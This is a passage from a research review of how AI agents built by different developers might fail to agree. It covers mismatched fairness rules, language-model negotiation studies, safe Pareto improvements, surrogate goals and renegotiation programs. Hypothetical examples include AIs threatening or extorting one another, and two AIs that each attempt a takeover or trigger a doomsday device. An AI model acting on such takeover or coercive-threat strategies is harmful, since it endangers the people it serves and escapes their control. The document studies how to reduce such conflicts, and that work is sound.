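Two agents with different rules score 0.12 or 0.92 depending on which agent follows which rule, probably because the players' positions differ. If the agent that gains more from Cooperation coins follows the total-payoff rule and the other follows the rule that penalises inequality, each has the rule that favours it. The second agent takes a Disagreement coin, believing this to be fair. The first treats this as a defection and punishes it by waiting, so neither collects anything. If the agents swap rules, neither claims more than the other is willing to give. The same pattern appeared when two parties divided ten units under the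 Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, where conflict arose only when each party held the rule that favoured it. In the concert game, any mismatch causes conflict because it sends the players to different halls.

These results show how disagreement over fairness can cause failure, but not how often it would. In the concert game, the researchers discarded training runs in which a pair meant to maximise the total payoff had settled on the egalitarian outcome. That is reasonable in an experiment about the effects of disagreement, but it removed cases where agents with different instructions would have been compatible. In the bargaining Coin Game, nearly all LOLA agents learned something close to the egalitarian outcome. The researchers labelled the ones slightly nearer the highest total payoff "utilitarian", and found little extra failure when these were paired with the rest.

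The agents were also very small by current standards. Some amTFT agents trained for 800 games of 20 rounds each. They knew each other's exact rewards, which real companies would have little reason to reveal.

The researchers adjusted each algorithm until it gave the best results in self-play. A company that can test its agents only against each other would do the same, and those tests would not reveal a score of 0.12 against another developer's agent.

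### Agents that change their idea of fairness

Stastny and colleagues define a *norm* as a set of policies that count as proper behaviour, a test for detecting departures from it, and a punishment for those departures. A *norm-adaptive* agent has more than one norm and chooses between them based on what it has seen so far.

They built a simple version by giving amTFT a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. The agent starts with one of them. If its partner seems to be following a different acceptable welfare function, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that no acceptable welfare function explains. The original algorithm mistakenly ignored disagreements over welfare functions in the concert game and treated them as cheating in the bargaining Coin Game.

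In the concert game, the new agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. For example, if both agents accept both rules and choose at random, they have an even chance of matching on each attempt, and they choose again whenever they end up at different concerts. The chance that they are still apart after five attempts is 1 in 32.

In the bargaining Coin Game, making the other agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and making only the first agent flexible raised it to 0.91. A developer can therefore prevent much of the damage without an agreement, which weakens the argument that developers must coordinate.

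### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent that meets a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn agent's rule. Suppose Anna's and Boris's developers can each choose between an agent that accepts both rules and one that insists on the rule its owner prefers. If both agents are flexible, they settle on each concert half the time. Ignoring the evenings they lose while adjusting, the payoffs per evening are:

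| | Boris's agent is flexible | Boris's agent insists on the egalitarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's agent is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Anna's agent insists on the utilitarian rule** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

The developers are again playing Chicken. If Boris's agent is flexible, Anna's developer gains by making hers stubborn, and vice versa. If both developers make their agents stubborn for this reason, Anna and Boris spend every evening apart. A flexible agent helps a developer who expects to face stubborn ones, but it also gives other developers a reason to build stubborn agents. The extreme case is Torges's system that accepts every proposal, which never causes a conflict but can always be exploited.

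A mathematical result in the paper's appendix shows that better engineering cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose that both rules are stable, meaning that nobody gains by departing from a rule that the other player follows. Let $\pi^w$ be a pair of policies that follows the rule $w$, and $\pi^{w'}$ a pair that follows the rule $w'$. If player 1 follows $w$ while player 2 follows $w'$, then

$$V_1(\pi_1^{w}, \pi_2^{w'}) \le V_1(\pi^{w'}) \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi_1^{w}, \pi_2^{w'}) \le V_2(\pi^{w}).$$

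In the concert game, Anna gets 2 per evening when both agents follow the egalitarian rule. If she could get more by sending a utilitarian agent against Boris's egalitarian one, she would have a reason to switch, so the egalitarian rule is stable only if she gets at most 2 by doing this. By the same reasoning, Boris can get at most 1, which is what he gets when both agents follow the utilitarian rule. The best result within these limits is 2 for Anna and 1 for Boris. They reach it by going to Bach together on a third of evenings, to Stravinsky together on another third, and to different concerts on the rest. Agents that nobody can exploit must therefore waste at least one evening in three when their developers have chosen different rules.

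This holds even if the agents can talk to each other. It also resembles the policy of rejecting unfair demands with some probability, which deters greed only because it sometimes ends in conflict. The loss can be much larger than a third. Stastny and colleagues also prove that some agents that follow reasonable rules will punish each other for the rest of the game once they detect a departure.

The limit applies to agents that follow different rules. If the developers had agreed that their agents would toss a coin, both agents could follow that rule, and nobody would need to waste an evening or give in. Flexibility reduces the need for an agreement between developers, but they still have a reason to make one.

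*Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pattern with different simulated players. In its version of the concert game, two non-learning players of the same type each stuck to their own preferred outcome, and both got nothing. Against learning players, that type always got its preferred outcome because the learners adapted to it.

### Do language models clash?

Companies now build most of their agents on large language models, which are trained on text and can negotiate in ordinary language. Many researchers have made models from different developers bargain with each other. If separately trained agents clash as readily as the small learners did, these experiments should show it.

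So far, separate training has mostly not kept agents from reaching agreement. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand for the product was high or low, and a deal was worth less the longer it took. In one part of the study, the three developers' flagship models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, negotiated with each other, each as buyer in some negotiations and seller in others. Each of the six pairings negotiated 240 times, and all 1,440 negotiations ended in agreement.

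The models did bargain differently with copies of themselves. The buyer's share of the gains averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The flagships differed even more. GPT-5.2 kept 62% as the seller, while Qwen3-Max took 91% as the buyer. Those shares add up to 153%, so they could not both get them when GPT-5.2 sold to Qwen3-Max. They still reached a deal every time, and Qwen3-Max got about 59%.

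Their usual shares were therefore not fixed demands. The models gave way when they met resistance, some more than others. Qwen3-Max kept only 34% of the gains when selling to GPT-5.2 and 21% when selling to Gemini-3-Pro. The flexible agents in the 2021 experiments lost out in the same way. The study's least capable group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19% of negotiations, despite instructions not to.

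The models also took an average of three rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the game's theoretical solution. Under the study's assumptions about how much value is lost to delay, this eliminated between 21% and 34% of the possible gains.

Some evidence from an older generation of models points the other way. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that models generally reached more deals with models of the same family than with models of other families, and that the difference was largest for Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's gpt-4o did better within its own family in four of five simulated markets, although the smaller gpt-4o-mini was an exception. Torges would predict this, but families also differ in other ways. A model may lose deals because its opponent is a tougher negotiator, even if both have the same idea of a fair price. The evidence on intercultural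 play among people has the same weakness.

Other studies fall between these two. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), each frontier model bargained with five opponents over trades that could benefit both sides. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached a deal 96.7% of the time as a buyer and 91.7% of the time as a seller, the lowest rate of any seller. OpenAI's o3 opened by asking for about three times its cost, while the others asked for about twice theirs. But o3 still reached a deal most of the time because it conceded later.

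Agents can also agree often and still waste much of the possible gain. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks and found that they reached agreement easily, but their agreements were rarely efficient. Claude's deals came close to the highest possible total gain 21.2% of the time and GPT-5.4's 14.5% of the time. Only about 8% of each model's deals were both efficient and reasonably even. Still, even a poor compromise avoids conflict, which is the main concern of people worried about catastrophe.

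### Instructions can produce the clash

Agents tend to agree less often when they are told to be selfish or aggressive. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), language models usually managed to coordinate in a repeated version of the concert game. When the prompt gave them a selfish personality, coordination collapsed and payoffs were low. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), driving agents reached agreement in 750 of 1,080 bargaining attempts (69.4%). Pairs with a fairness goal generally agreed more often than pairs in which both agents had an aggressive goal. Every breakdown involved an escalating exchange of hostile moves, compared with 2.7% of the successful attempts.

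The people who write such instructions are often the developers' customers. In Liang and Xu's study, how patient the prompt made each agent accounted for 90% of the variation in the buyer's share that the design could explain, far more than the model's capability did. Any agreement between developers would therefore have to cover what customers can tell an agent to do. Two companies could train their models to follow the same fairness rule, and the models could still clash if one customer wrote "never accept less than 60%".

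Instructions about fairness seem to influence agents less. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), language-model agents negotiated after receiving different ethical frameworks. An agent given one framework did not consistently score best on that framework's measure. The results suggested that the models already leaned towards giving extra weight to whoever is worst off. If models follow assigned rules this loosely, two of them are less likely to end up like Anna's and Boris's agents. But written guidelines, one of the things Torges thought developers might agree on, also become less reliable for making agents compatible.

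### Are models becoming more alike?

Developers would have little left to agree on if their models all came to bargain in the same way. The broadest comparison is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which covers 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were similar in how well they coordinated and how many steps ahead they reasoned, but their cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than its size or generation did.

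The result more relevant to bargaining is that cooperative models did not demand less than uncooperative ones. When models from different developers played each other, their average demands were between 32% and 51% of what was available. Two models that each averaged 51% would together demand, on average, only 2 percentage points more than was available, although demands in individual games could clash by more.

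The games made this apparent convergence easier. When two players divide 100 tokens and nothing distinguishes them, an even split is the obvious answer. The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all recommend it, and the utilitarian rule is consistent with it. Affonso's concert games are symmetric too, paying (10, 7) at one concert and (7, 10) at the other. Stastny and colleagues chose asymmetric games because reasonable rules conflict in them. Also, the 16 models that played each other were mostly cheaper ones. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per condition.

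In Liang and Xu's negotiations, one side had an advantage, but all nine models still split the gains more evenly than they would in theory. When the seller could wait much longer than the buyer, the buyer's theoretical share was about 13% of the gains, but buyers got 40%. When the buyer had the advantage, the theoretical share was about 91%, and buyers got 71%. A shared habit of splitting the difference would prevent many conflicts without developers having to agree on it.

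It is less clear whether the habit would hold in harder cases. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that language models rank different ideas of fairness in the same order as people do, but are stricter about what counts as fair. About half the time, people accepted a share that met only a relaxed standard of fairness. Most models accepted such shares far less often, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. Strict models will agree if they share a standard, but they have little room for compromise if their standards differ slightly.

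Models may be less strict when their own payoff is at stake. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four model families with people in the ultimatum game. All except DeepSeek were willing to accept smaller offers than people were. The two findings are compatible because they come from different models and tasks. Together they suggest that asking a model what is fair is a poor way to predict which offers it will refuse.

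The experiments with language models also don't let agents bind themselves to a demand before learning what the other side wants, which is what makes Kokotajlo's argument frightening. In Liang and Xu's study, for example, an agent could always make another offer. The bargaining game in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer. Two players who cannot talk simultaneously assign each disk in a set to one player or the other. If they agree about a disk, the chosen player gets its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of its value. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a simple cooperative strategy. But its opponents were recorded choices by people, so the result is little evidence of how two models from different developers would bargain. A better test would have models from several developers make irrevocable demands in an asymmetric game, without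 seeing each other's demands first.

Even a reassuring result from such a test might not last. Affonso found that cooperation by OpenAI's small models in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while cooperation by Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over a similar period. Trial and error, one of Torges's routes to compatibility without an agreement, works only if the adjustments carry over to later versions. If behaviour can change this much between releases, a developer that has adjusted its agent to suit a rival's may have to start again a few months later.

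## 2022 to 2026: agreements that need no shared idea of fairness

Most of the proposals so far ask developers to choose a fairness rule, or a procedure for choosing one. The agents that Stastny and colleagues trained lost most when each side's rule favoured that side. A newer group of proposals avoids this choice by leaving each agent's demands alone and changing what happens when the demands conflict.

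A *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI) is a change to how all parties bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer developed the idea in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (2022) for players who hand a decision to representatives.

### The Demand Game

Their main example is a dispute between two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, over a desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission, led by Alice in one country and Bob in the other, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. A commission decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

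| | Bob: army, demands | Bob: army, refrains | Bob: no army, demands | Bob: no army, refrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice: army, demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice: army, refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Alice: no army, demands** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice: no army, refrains** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

An armed country will invade an unarmed one, so each side does better with an army whatever the other does. That leaves the four cells at the top left, which form a game of Chicken. If both commissions demand the desert, the countries fight and each gets −3.

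The parliaments could agree that both will refrain, which is worth 1 to each. But a parliament that expects its own commission to win the desert, worth 2, would refuse. Oesterheld and Conitzer also assume that the parliaments cannot put probabilities on what their commissions will do, so they cannot calculate an expected payoff to compare with an offer.

Instead, both parliaments change their instructions. Each tells its commission to choose only between the two unarmed options, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war. They could do this by paying the commissions according to a new table:

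| | Bob: no army, demands | Bob: no army, refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: no army, demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Alice: no army, refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are the same as in the armed game, so Alice and Bob should play it the same way. If Alice would have won the desert before, she still wins it. If both would have demanded it, both still do, and each commission scores −3, but no war breaks out and the countries get 1 each. Suppose each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as it would in the game's symmetric equilibrium. Each country then expects 0.75 under the old instructions and 1 under the new ones. The gain comes entirely from the one case in sixteen that would have ended in war.

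Formally, let $\Gamma$ be the original game and $\Gamma^s$ the game that the new instructions create. Let $\Pi(\Gamma)$ be the outcome the representatives reach when they play $\Gamma$, and let $u$ give the original players' true payoffs. Then $\Gamma^s$ is an SPI on $\Gamma$ if, for every player $i$,

$$u_i(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \ \ge\ u_i(\Pi(\Gamma)) \quad \text{with certainty.}$$

The parliaments need only two assumptions about $\Pi$ and do not have to know what it is. The first is that representatives never pick an option that is worse than some other option whatever the opponent does, and that deleting such options would not change their play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The second assumption seems less secure for language models, which may react to the word "war" as well as to the payoff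 attached to it.

The instructions must also be conditional. If Aliceland disarmed no matter what, Bobbesia could order Bob to raise an army, and would get 5 while Aliceland got −5. Each parliament therefore gives the new instruction only if the other does too.

The same reasoning can help someone who sets the rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers a person who decides which game Alice and Bob will play. Whether Chicken is better for them than a guaranteed $5 each depends on how they would play it. But for some pairs of games, one is better for both players no matter how they resolve it.

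### Surrogate goals

In the Demand Game, the commissions treat something harmless as though it were a war. Baumann had proposed a similar trick against threats in 2017. A *surrogate goal* is an extra aim that a developer gives an agent so that others will threaten it instead of something the agent's owner values. For example, the agent might dislike a stranger deleting a worthless file as much as a stranger destroying its owner's data centre. An extortionist can then threaten to delete the file. If the agent refuses to pay and the extortionist carries out the threat, the owner loses nothing.

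The threatener has to prefer the harmless threat, so it should be slightly cheaper to carry out. Take Clifton's target, which loses 20 if it concedes and 100 if the threatener carries out the original threat. Suppose that the threatener gains 20 from a concession, that the original threat costs it 10 to carry out and the harmless one 9, and that the target concedes to either threat 60% of the time:

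| | Original threat | Harmless threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Threatener expects** | $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 10 = 8$ | $0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 9 = 8.4$ |
| **Target's owner expects** | $-0.6 \times 20 - 0.4 \times 100 = -52$ | $-0.6 \times 20 = -12$ |

Both sides gain. A surrogate goal removes only the damage from threats that fail. The owner still pays up 60% of the time, so extortion continues.

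The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that an agent can get this result without new preferences if it concedes as readily to a harmless threat as to an equally credible original one. A developer can also make the harmless threat a little more rewarding, to compensate the threatener for the risk that the agent does not really care about the file.

That risk is the main weakness of surrogate goals. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), which tries to make agents built on language models respond to surrogate threats the same way as to original ones, stresses that surrogate goals work only if they are credible. It adds that, unlike a commitment never to give in to threats, they do not harm the threatener or require their designer to judge which side has the stronger bargaining position. A developer might be tempted to also make the agent concede less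 to original threats, but if the threatener fails to notice the surrogate goal, the agent will handle those threats in a way its owner may not have wanted.

### Renegotiation

Agents can also keep their goals but change what they do if bargaining fails. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's example, two AIs, A and B, negotiate over a successor's values. If they fail to agree, each will try to take over. A is inclined to demand a 50% share of the successor's values. B is inclined to demand 80% and to trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

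Each AI can put its original strategy inside a *renegotiation program*, which behaves as before unless the other side has a renegotiation program too:

| | If the other has no renegotiation program | If the other has one |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | Demand 50% | Demand 50%. If B refuses, propose that both attempt a takeover without doomsday devices |
| **B** | Demand 80%, and trigger the device if A refuses | Demand 80%. If A refuses, propose the same |

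The proposals match, so both attempt a takeover and nobody triggers the device. This is still a bad outcome, but both prefer it to the alternative.

B loses nothing by putting away the device, its best threat, because A's program makes the same demand whether or not B has a renegotiation program. A was going to insist on 50% in spite of the device. If A had been inclined to give in to the device, its program would still give in. The agents make the conflict milder but commit to bargain as if it were as terrible as before.

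They could go further and replace the fight with a simulation, honouring the result as if the war had taken place. A lottery could also replace the fight. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two parties who would by default fight over territory, but could instead hold a lottery in which each side's chance matches its chance of winning the war. In Fearon's example, where each side has an even chance of winning $100 and war costs each $20, a lottery would be worth $50 to each side on average and a war $30.

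The Center on Long-Term Risk cites single combat as a historical precedent, along with *counting coup*, the practice among some Native American peoples of winning honour by touching an enemy instead of killing him. It says the analogies have important limits. For example, an army whose champion has lost can still attack.

### Promises that anyone can check afterwards

Bobbesia has to believe that Alice's commission will treat a harmless clash as a war, but this is hard to confirm if the decision happens in somebody's head. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for SPIs that use only promises whose breach would be visible to anyone watching. A court could enforce such promises, or a party could keep them to protect its reputation.

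One of their examples needs a promise from only one side. Alice, now a contract lawyer, is negotiating a contract with Bob. She can put loopholes in the fine print, and he can protect himself by insisting on a simple contract, which is less useful to both. By default, she adds loopholes and he insists on simplicity. If she promises their friends that she won't add any, and breaking the promise would embarrass her enough, Bob has no reason to insist. Each can still make a low, medium or high demand, and their demands can still clash, but every combination is now worth 1 more to each of them. For instance, two medium demands give (5, 5) instead of (4, 4).

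Their other main device is a *token game*, in which the parties write down their moves on paper and have promised in advance what each pair of moves will make them do. Two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has opened. By default, each claims the disputed part, either by sending its navy or by making an announcement:

| Default outcome | Payoffs by default | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
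| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Every payoff $v$ becomes $0.6v + 2$, so the token game has the same structure as the original, and the countries should play it in the same way. The extra value comes from giving one country control of the whole seaway, including the other's established part. Neither country would accept this without the token game. It is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser, a total of 7 instead of 5. To produce (5, 2), the countries use a public lottery that gives the stronger claimant a two-thirds chance of getting the whole seaway.

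Some conflict remains, because the countries have to promise to share control half the time and go to war the other half to produce (−4, −4). Alice's commission could treat a harmless clash as a war because parliament had changed the commission's goals. In a token game, however, the countries play for their own real payoffs, so a clash has to stay bad enough that they play as they would have before.

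This restricts the method severely. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that in a two-player game no token game of this type works if two or more of the default outcomes are Pareto-optimal. Neither player can gain from a change to such an outcome unless the other loses, so the rule that converts old payoffs into new ones must leave it unchanged. For each player the rule is a straight line, so if it leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves them all unchanged. The method therefore fails in the Demand Game, where (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) are all Pareto-optimal and only war is wasteful. It will fail in many disputes over a fixed resource for the same reason.

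If all the parties can credibly reveal what they would have done by default, the restriction no longer applies. They can promise to carry out their default choices unless these lead to a wasteful outcome, which they would replace with a better one. An SPI then exists whenever at least one default outcome is not Pareto-optimal. A player might be able to reveal its default if, for example, it had been planning to follow the recommendation of a forthcoming paper. Renegotiation programs do much the same with source code.

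### Would each agent choose to take part?

An SPI makes everybody better off if everybody adopts it, but each agent still has to want to adopt it. Oesterheld and Conitzer's parliaments had no probabilities to work with. DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents that have beliefs about each other, which may be wrong. Each agent chooses whatever program looks best given its beliefs, and the programs can read each other's code.

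In their example, two people have their AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three slots. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, and slot 2 reverses these payoffs. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, the two people don't meet and both get nothing.

Each side believes the other's program will probably demand its own side's favourite slot but give way to a program that never concedes. Given that belief, each side's best choice is a program that never concedes, so both choose one and they never meet.

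A renegotiation program first checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If so, it works out what the two original programs would have done, and if the result is wasteful, it proposes something better, such as slot 3. If the proposals match, both programs carry them out. Otherwise, both do what the original programs would have done. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that if an agent is certain nobody will punish it for being willing to renegotiate, putting its original program inside a renegotiation program never lowers its expected payoff. They assume that such an agent will therefore renegotiate.

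The two people still have to choose which improvement to propose. The first would rather replace a failed meeting with slot 1 than slot 3, and the second would rather have slot 2. If each insists, their proposals don't match and neither improvement takes effect. Oesterheld and Conitzer called this the *SPI selection problem*. It looks like the original bargaining problem again, or like Torges's regress of rules for choosing rules.

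DiGiovanni and colleagues give a partial solution. Each program lists all the outcomes it would accept, instead of proposing one improvement, and the two pick an outcome on both lists. The first person's program can safely list every outcome that gives the second person exactly 1, including slot 1 and any lottery between slots 1 and 3. None of these gives the second person more than they would get by conceding slot 1, so listing them doesn't reward stubbornness. The second person's program can likewise list every outcome that gives the first person exactly 1. The outcome (1, 1) is on both lists, so at worst they meet in slot 3.

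The general result uses the *Pareto meet minimum*, the lowest payoff a player gets in any Pareto-optimal outcome. If $E$ is the set of Pareto-optimal outcomes, then for player $i$ it is

$$u_i^{\mathrm{PMM}} = \min_{a \in E} u_i(a).$$

This is roughly what a player gets by conceding everything without a fight. The theorem states that, under certain assumptions, each agent does at least as well, in its own judgment, if it extends its list in this way. If all the agents do so, none ends up below its Pareto meet minimum.

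For Anna and Boris, whose two concerts are worth (4, 1) and (2, 2), the guarantee is 2 for Anna and 1 for Boris. Stastny and colleagues' proof implies that this is the most they can get if their agents follow different stable rules that nobody can exploit. Renegotiation would therefore give them as much as such agents can get, but an agreement to toss a coin would be worth more to both.

The guarantee gives each country only the payoff it would get by conceding fully. In the Demand Game, if full concession means letting the other country take the desert, each country's minimum is 0, well above the −3 of war. If it means disarming and suffering an invasion, the minimum is −5, which is worse than war, so the guarantee adds nothing. Renegotiating repeatedly does not always help the programs do much better. If each expects the other to offer nearly everything in the final round, each makes tiny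 offers until then, and they finish barely above the minimum.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the agents commit simultaneously, or at least independently. If one commits first and announces it, it may influence what the other commits to, and its willingness to renegotiate might reveal something about its strength, which could change the incentives to take part. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work in which the core argument seems to hold without this assumption, but says it still has to check this.

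It also assumes each agent is certain that programs which don't renegotiate with it will treat it no worse for having offered to. An agent without this belief may fear that a reputation for softening conflicts will invite harder demands, and may prefer to look as dangerous as possible. The argument for the belief is that an agent can withdraw its offer from anyone who bargains harder because of it, which removes the reason to bargain harder.

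This works only if the other side looks closely enough to see the condition. An agent that worries about being manipulated through detailed information might check only whether its opponent uses SPIs at all, and demand more from any that does. The Center on Long-Term Risk also acknowledges a flaw in the published algorithm. The algorithm offers its fallback to any program of the right type, so an opponent has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. Making the offer conditional seems like a simple fix, but nobody has yet confirmed formally that it works.

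Finally, agents must be able to verify what the other side would have done in circumstances that never arose. B's program has to show that it would have demanded 80% even if A had refused to renegotiate. If A can't check this, it may suspect that B would have asked for 60% and raised its demand once A had made conflict safer. DiGiovanni had made the same objection to Yudkowsky's procedure of stepwise concessions. A surrogate goal might avoid this problem, because the other side may only have to verify that the agent has the goal, not how it would have behaved without it. However, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out, the ability to read an opponent's code might also make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

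The theorem also assumes that both agents know each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton had shown how programs could disclose private information conditionally, and DiGiovanni and colleagues expect that researchers could combine the two approaches.

### Cheaper conflict may bring higher demands

A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is safe for any given set of original strategies, but agents might choose different original strategies because they know an SPI will be used. Agents that expect a mild conflict may risk one more readily, just as people who have fire insurance may be less careful with matches.

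The earlier example of two AIs dividing 100 shows how much damage this could do. When a clash leaves both with nothing, a firm demand is worthwhile only if the AI making it is more than 80% sure the other's demand is revocable. If each is 60% sure, both make revocable demands and each gets 50.

Now suppose an SPI softens the clash so that each side gets 30 from it. The threshold falls to 50%, so both make firm demands and clash, and each gets 30, which is less than it would have got without the SPI.

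The Center on Long-Term Risk expects agents to take part only if this doesn't happen, and it offers two ways of making the condition precise:

- *Participation independence*: an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part.
- *Foreknowledge independence*: an agent makes the same demands as it would if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

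In the example, each AI can satisfy participation independence and still cause the loss. Once an AI has fixed a firm demand, it makes that demand whether or not the other turns out to use the SPI. The other therefore always gains by using the SPI, because it gets 30 instead of nothing. But if either AI had known beforehand that there would be no SPI, it would have made a revocable demand, so foreknowledge independence fails.

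The Center on Long-Term Risk says the precise argument for requiring foreknowledge independence is unclear, though some researchers consider it important. The example suggests one argument, that participation independence alone doesn't ensure that agents are better off than in a world without SPIs. Foreknowledge independence also helps if the other side refuses to take part, because the agent's demands are then no higher than they would have been otherwise, so the attempt has not made conflict more likely.

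It is also harder to achieve, because it covers every decision that led to the demand. Oesterheld gives the example of a person who plans to hand their resources to an AI in twenty years, and who makes many decisions differently in the meantime because the AI will have a surrogate goal. A possible remedy is to adopt the surrogate goal before setting any demands, so that whoever sets them minds a harmless threat as much as a real one.

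### Better than which alternative?

Oesterheld has raised a different doubt about his own framework. Showing that an SPI beats the default doesn't show that a party should choose it over every alternative, which he calls a gap in the framework's justification. In the Demand Game, the new instructions beat the default of telling the commissions to play the game as it stands. But Aliceland could instead publicly order Alice to send the army and demand the desert whatever happens. If Bobbesia had left the decision to Bob, he would see the order and refrain, since 0 is better than −3. Aliceland would then get 2 for certain, while the new instructions give it 0, 1 or 2.

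Oesterheld and Conitzer partly avoid this by assuming that the parliaments trust their commissions more than themselves. An AI developer, or an AI choosing how to instruct a subagent, may see no reason to treat delegation as the default. If both parliaments give the aggressive order, they end up in the war that the SPI was meant to prevent.

One reply is to use renegotiation programs, which aim to improve on any original strategy, including aggressive ones. A parliament determined to order an invasion can put the order inside a renegotiation program. If the other side yields, the parliament still gets 2. If the other side has given the same order, both can switch to something milder. This closes the gap as far as the theorem's assumptions hold. The other reply, which Oesterheld calls *decision factorization*, is to make the decisions separately. A party first decides whether to adopt a surrogate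 goal, holding its other choices fixed, and only then considers what else to commit to.

### What developers would still have to agree on

Under this approach, two developers can keep different ideas of fairness without revealing them to each other. One could train its agent on the Nash rule and the other on the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The agents would still clash when each followed the rule that favoured it, but with less harm. Developers who also want their agents to reach agreement more often would need something like the shared rules that Torges had in mind.

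Some changes don't require an agreement. One developer can give its agent a surrogate goal, just as Alice can promise not to write loopholes. The other side then responds in its own interest, and only has to notice the change and believe it is real.

Renegotiation also requires the agents to recognise each other's programs as the right type, so developers would need a common format. The agents also need a method for picking one outcome when several appear on both lists. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that neither side gains from one method over another, because each can adjust its list to suit the method. Choosing a method is therefore like choosing a programming language, and much easier than choosing a fairness rule.

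Agreeing on the milder conflict could be harder. Two sides that replace a war with a lottery must agree on the odds. Russia and Japan could not have done so in 1904, because they judged their chances too differently. Replacing the war with a simulation would require a simulator that both sides trusted. Clifton's method for calculating a common probability from shared evidence might help. Two sides can give up the worst weapons, as A and B do with the doomsday device, without agreeing on odds.

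The developers would also have to agree not to let their agents demand more because conflict had become less damaging. This may be the hardest part to write down, since it depends on what each agent would have demanded without the agreement.

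## 2022 to 2026: what must be settled early and what can wait

Even developers who don't try to settle what is fair have to make decisions about agents that do not exist yet. Someone has to choose the surrogate goals, or the common format that lets renegotiation programs recognise each other, and make sure that no agent raises its demands in response. A developer could reasonably argue that all of this can wait.

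### The case for waiting

Future AI systems will probably understand bargaining much better than people do now. If they are also aligned, they will want to avoid a ruinous conflict because it would harm the people they serve, and they will be better able to work out how. They may also differ so much from today's agents that a rule written now would not apply to them. For example, guidance on how a language model should word its offers would be of little use to two systems that bargain by exchanging programs.

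If people fix a rule before they understand its effects, the rule could itself be the kind of harmful early commitment they were trying to prevent. Kokotajlo's two agents ended up at war because each had adopted a sensible rule too soon and could not revise it. If two companies had carried out Clifton's most demanding proposal in 2020, they would have jointly chosen how all their agents learn, which is far more than researchers now ask of them. The theory is also still changing, and in April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk said it was not highly confident that it would stand by its definitions of participation independence and foreknowledge independence after more thought.

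Whether developers should wait depends partly on how likely they are to lose the opportunity in the meantime. Suppose they must choose between two arrangements, one worth 10 to them and the other worth 4, and having no arrangement is worth nothing. Today they would pick the better one 60% of the time, so deciding now is worth $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 4 = 7.6$. Their successors would pick it 95% of the time, for a value of 9.7. But if there is a probability $q$ that the chance to make either arrangement is lost before then, waiting is worth only $9.7(1 - q)$. Waiting is therefore better if $q$ is below about 22%.

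Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked in 2022 when work on conflict achieves something that capable, aligned agents would not achieve on their own. In this example, it does if the 95% is too optimistic or $q$ is large.

### Would later agents decide better?

In a 2023 reply to a commenter, DiGiovanni agreed that some of the work could safely wait, but less than the commenter had suggested. He argued that commitment races are subtle and unlike the problems on which general systems become competent. A system can be very good at problems that involve nobody else, or at helping a group reach an outcome all its members want, and still handle a race badly. He thought it complacent to assume that the first very capable systems would definitely be better at handling these races than people who have specialised in them.

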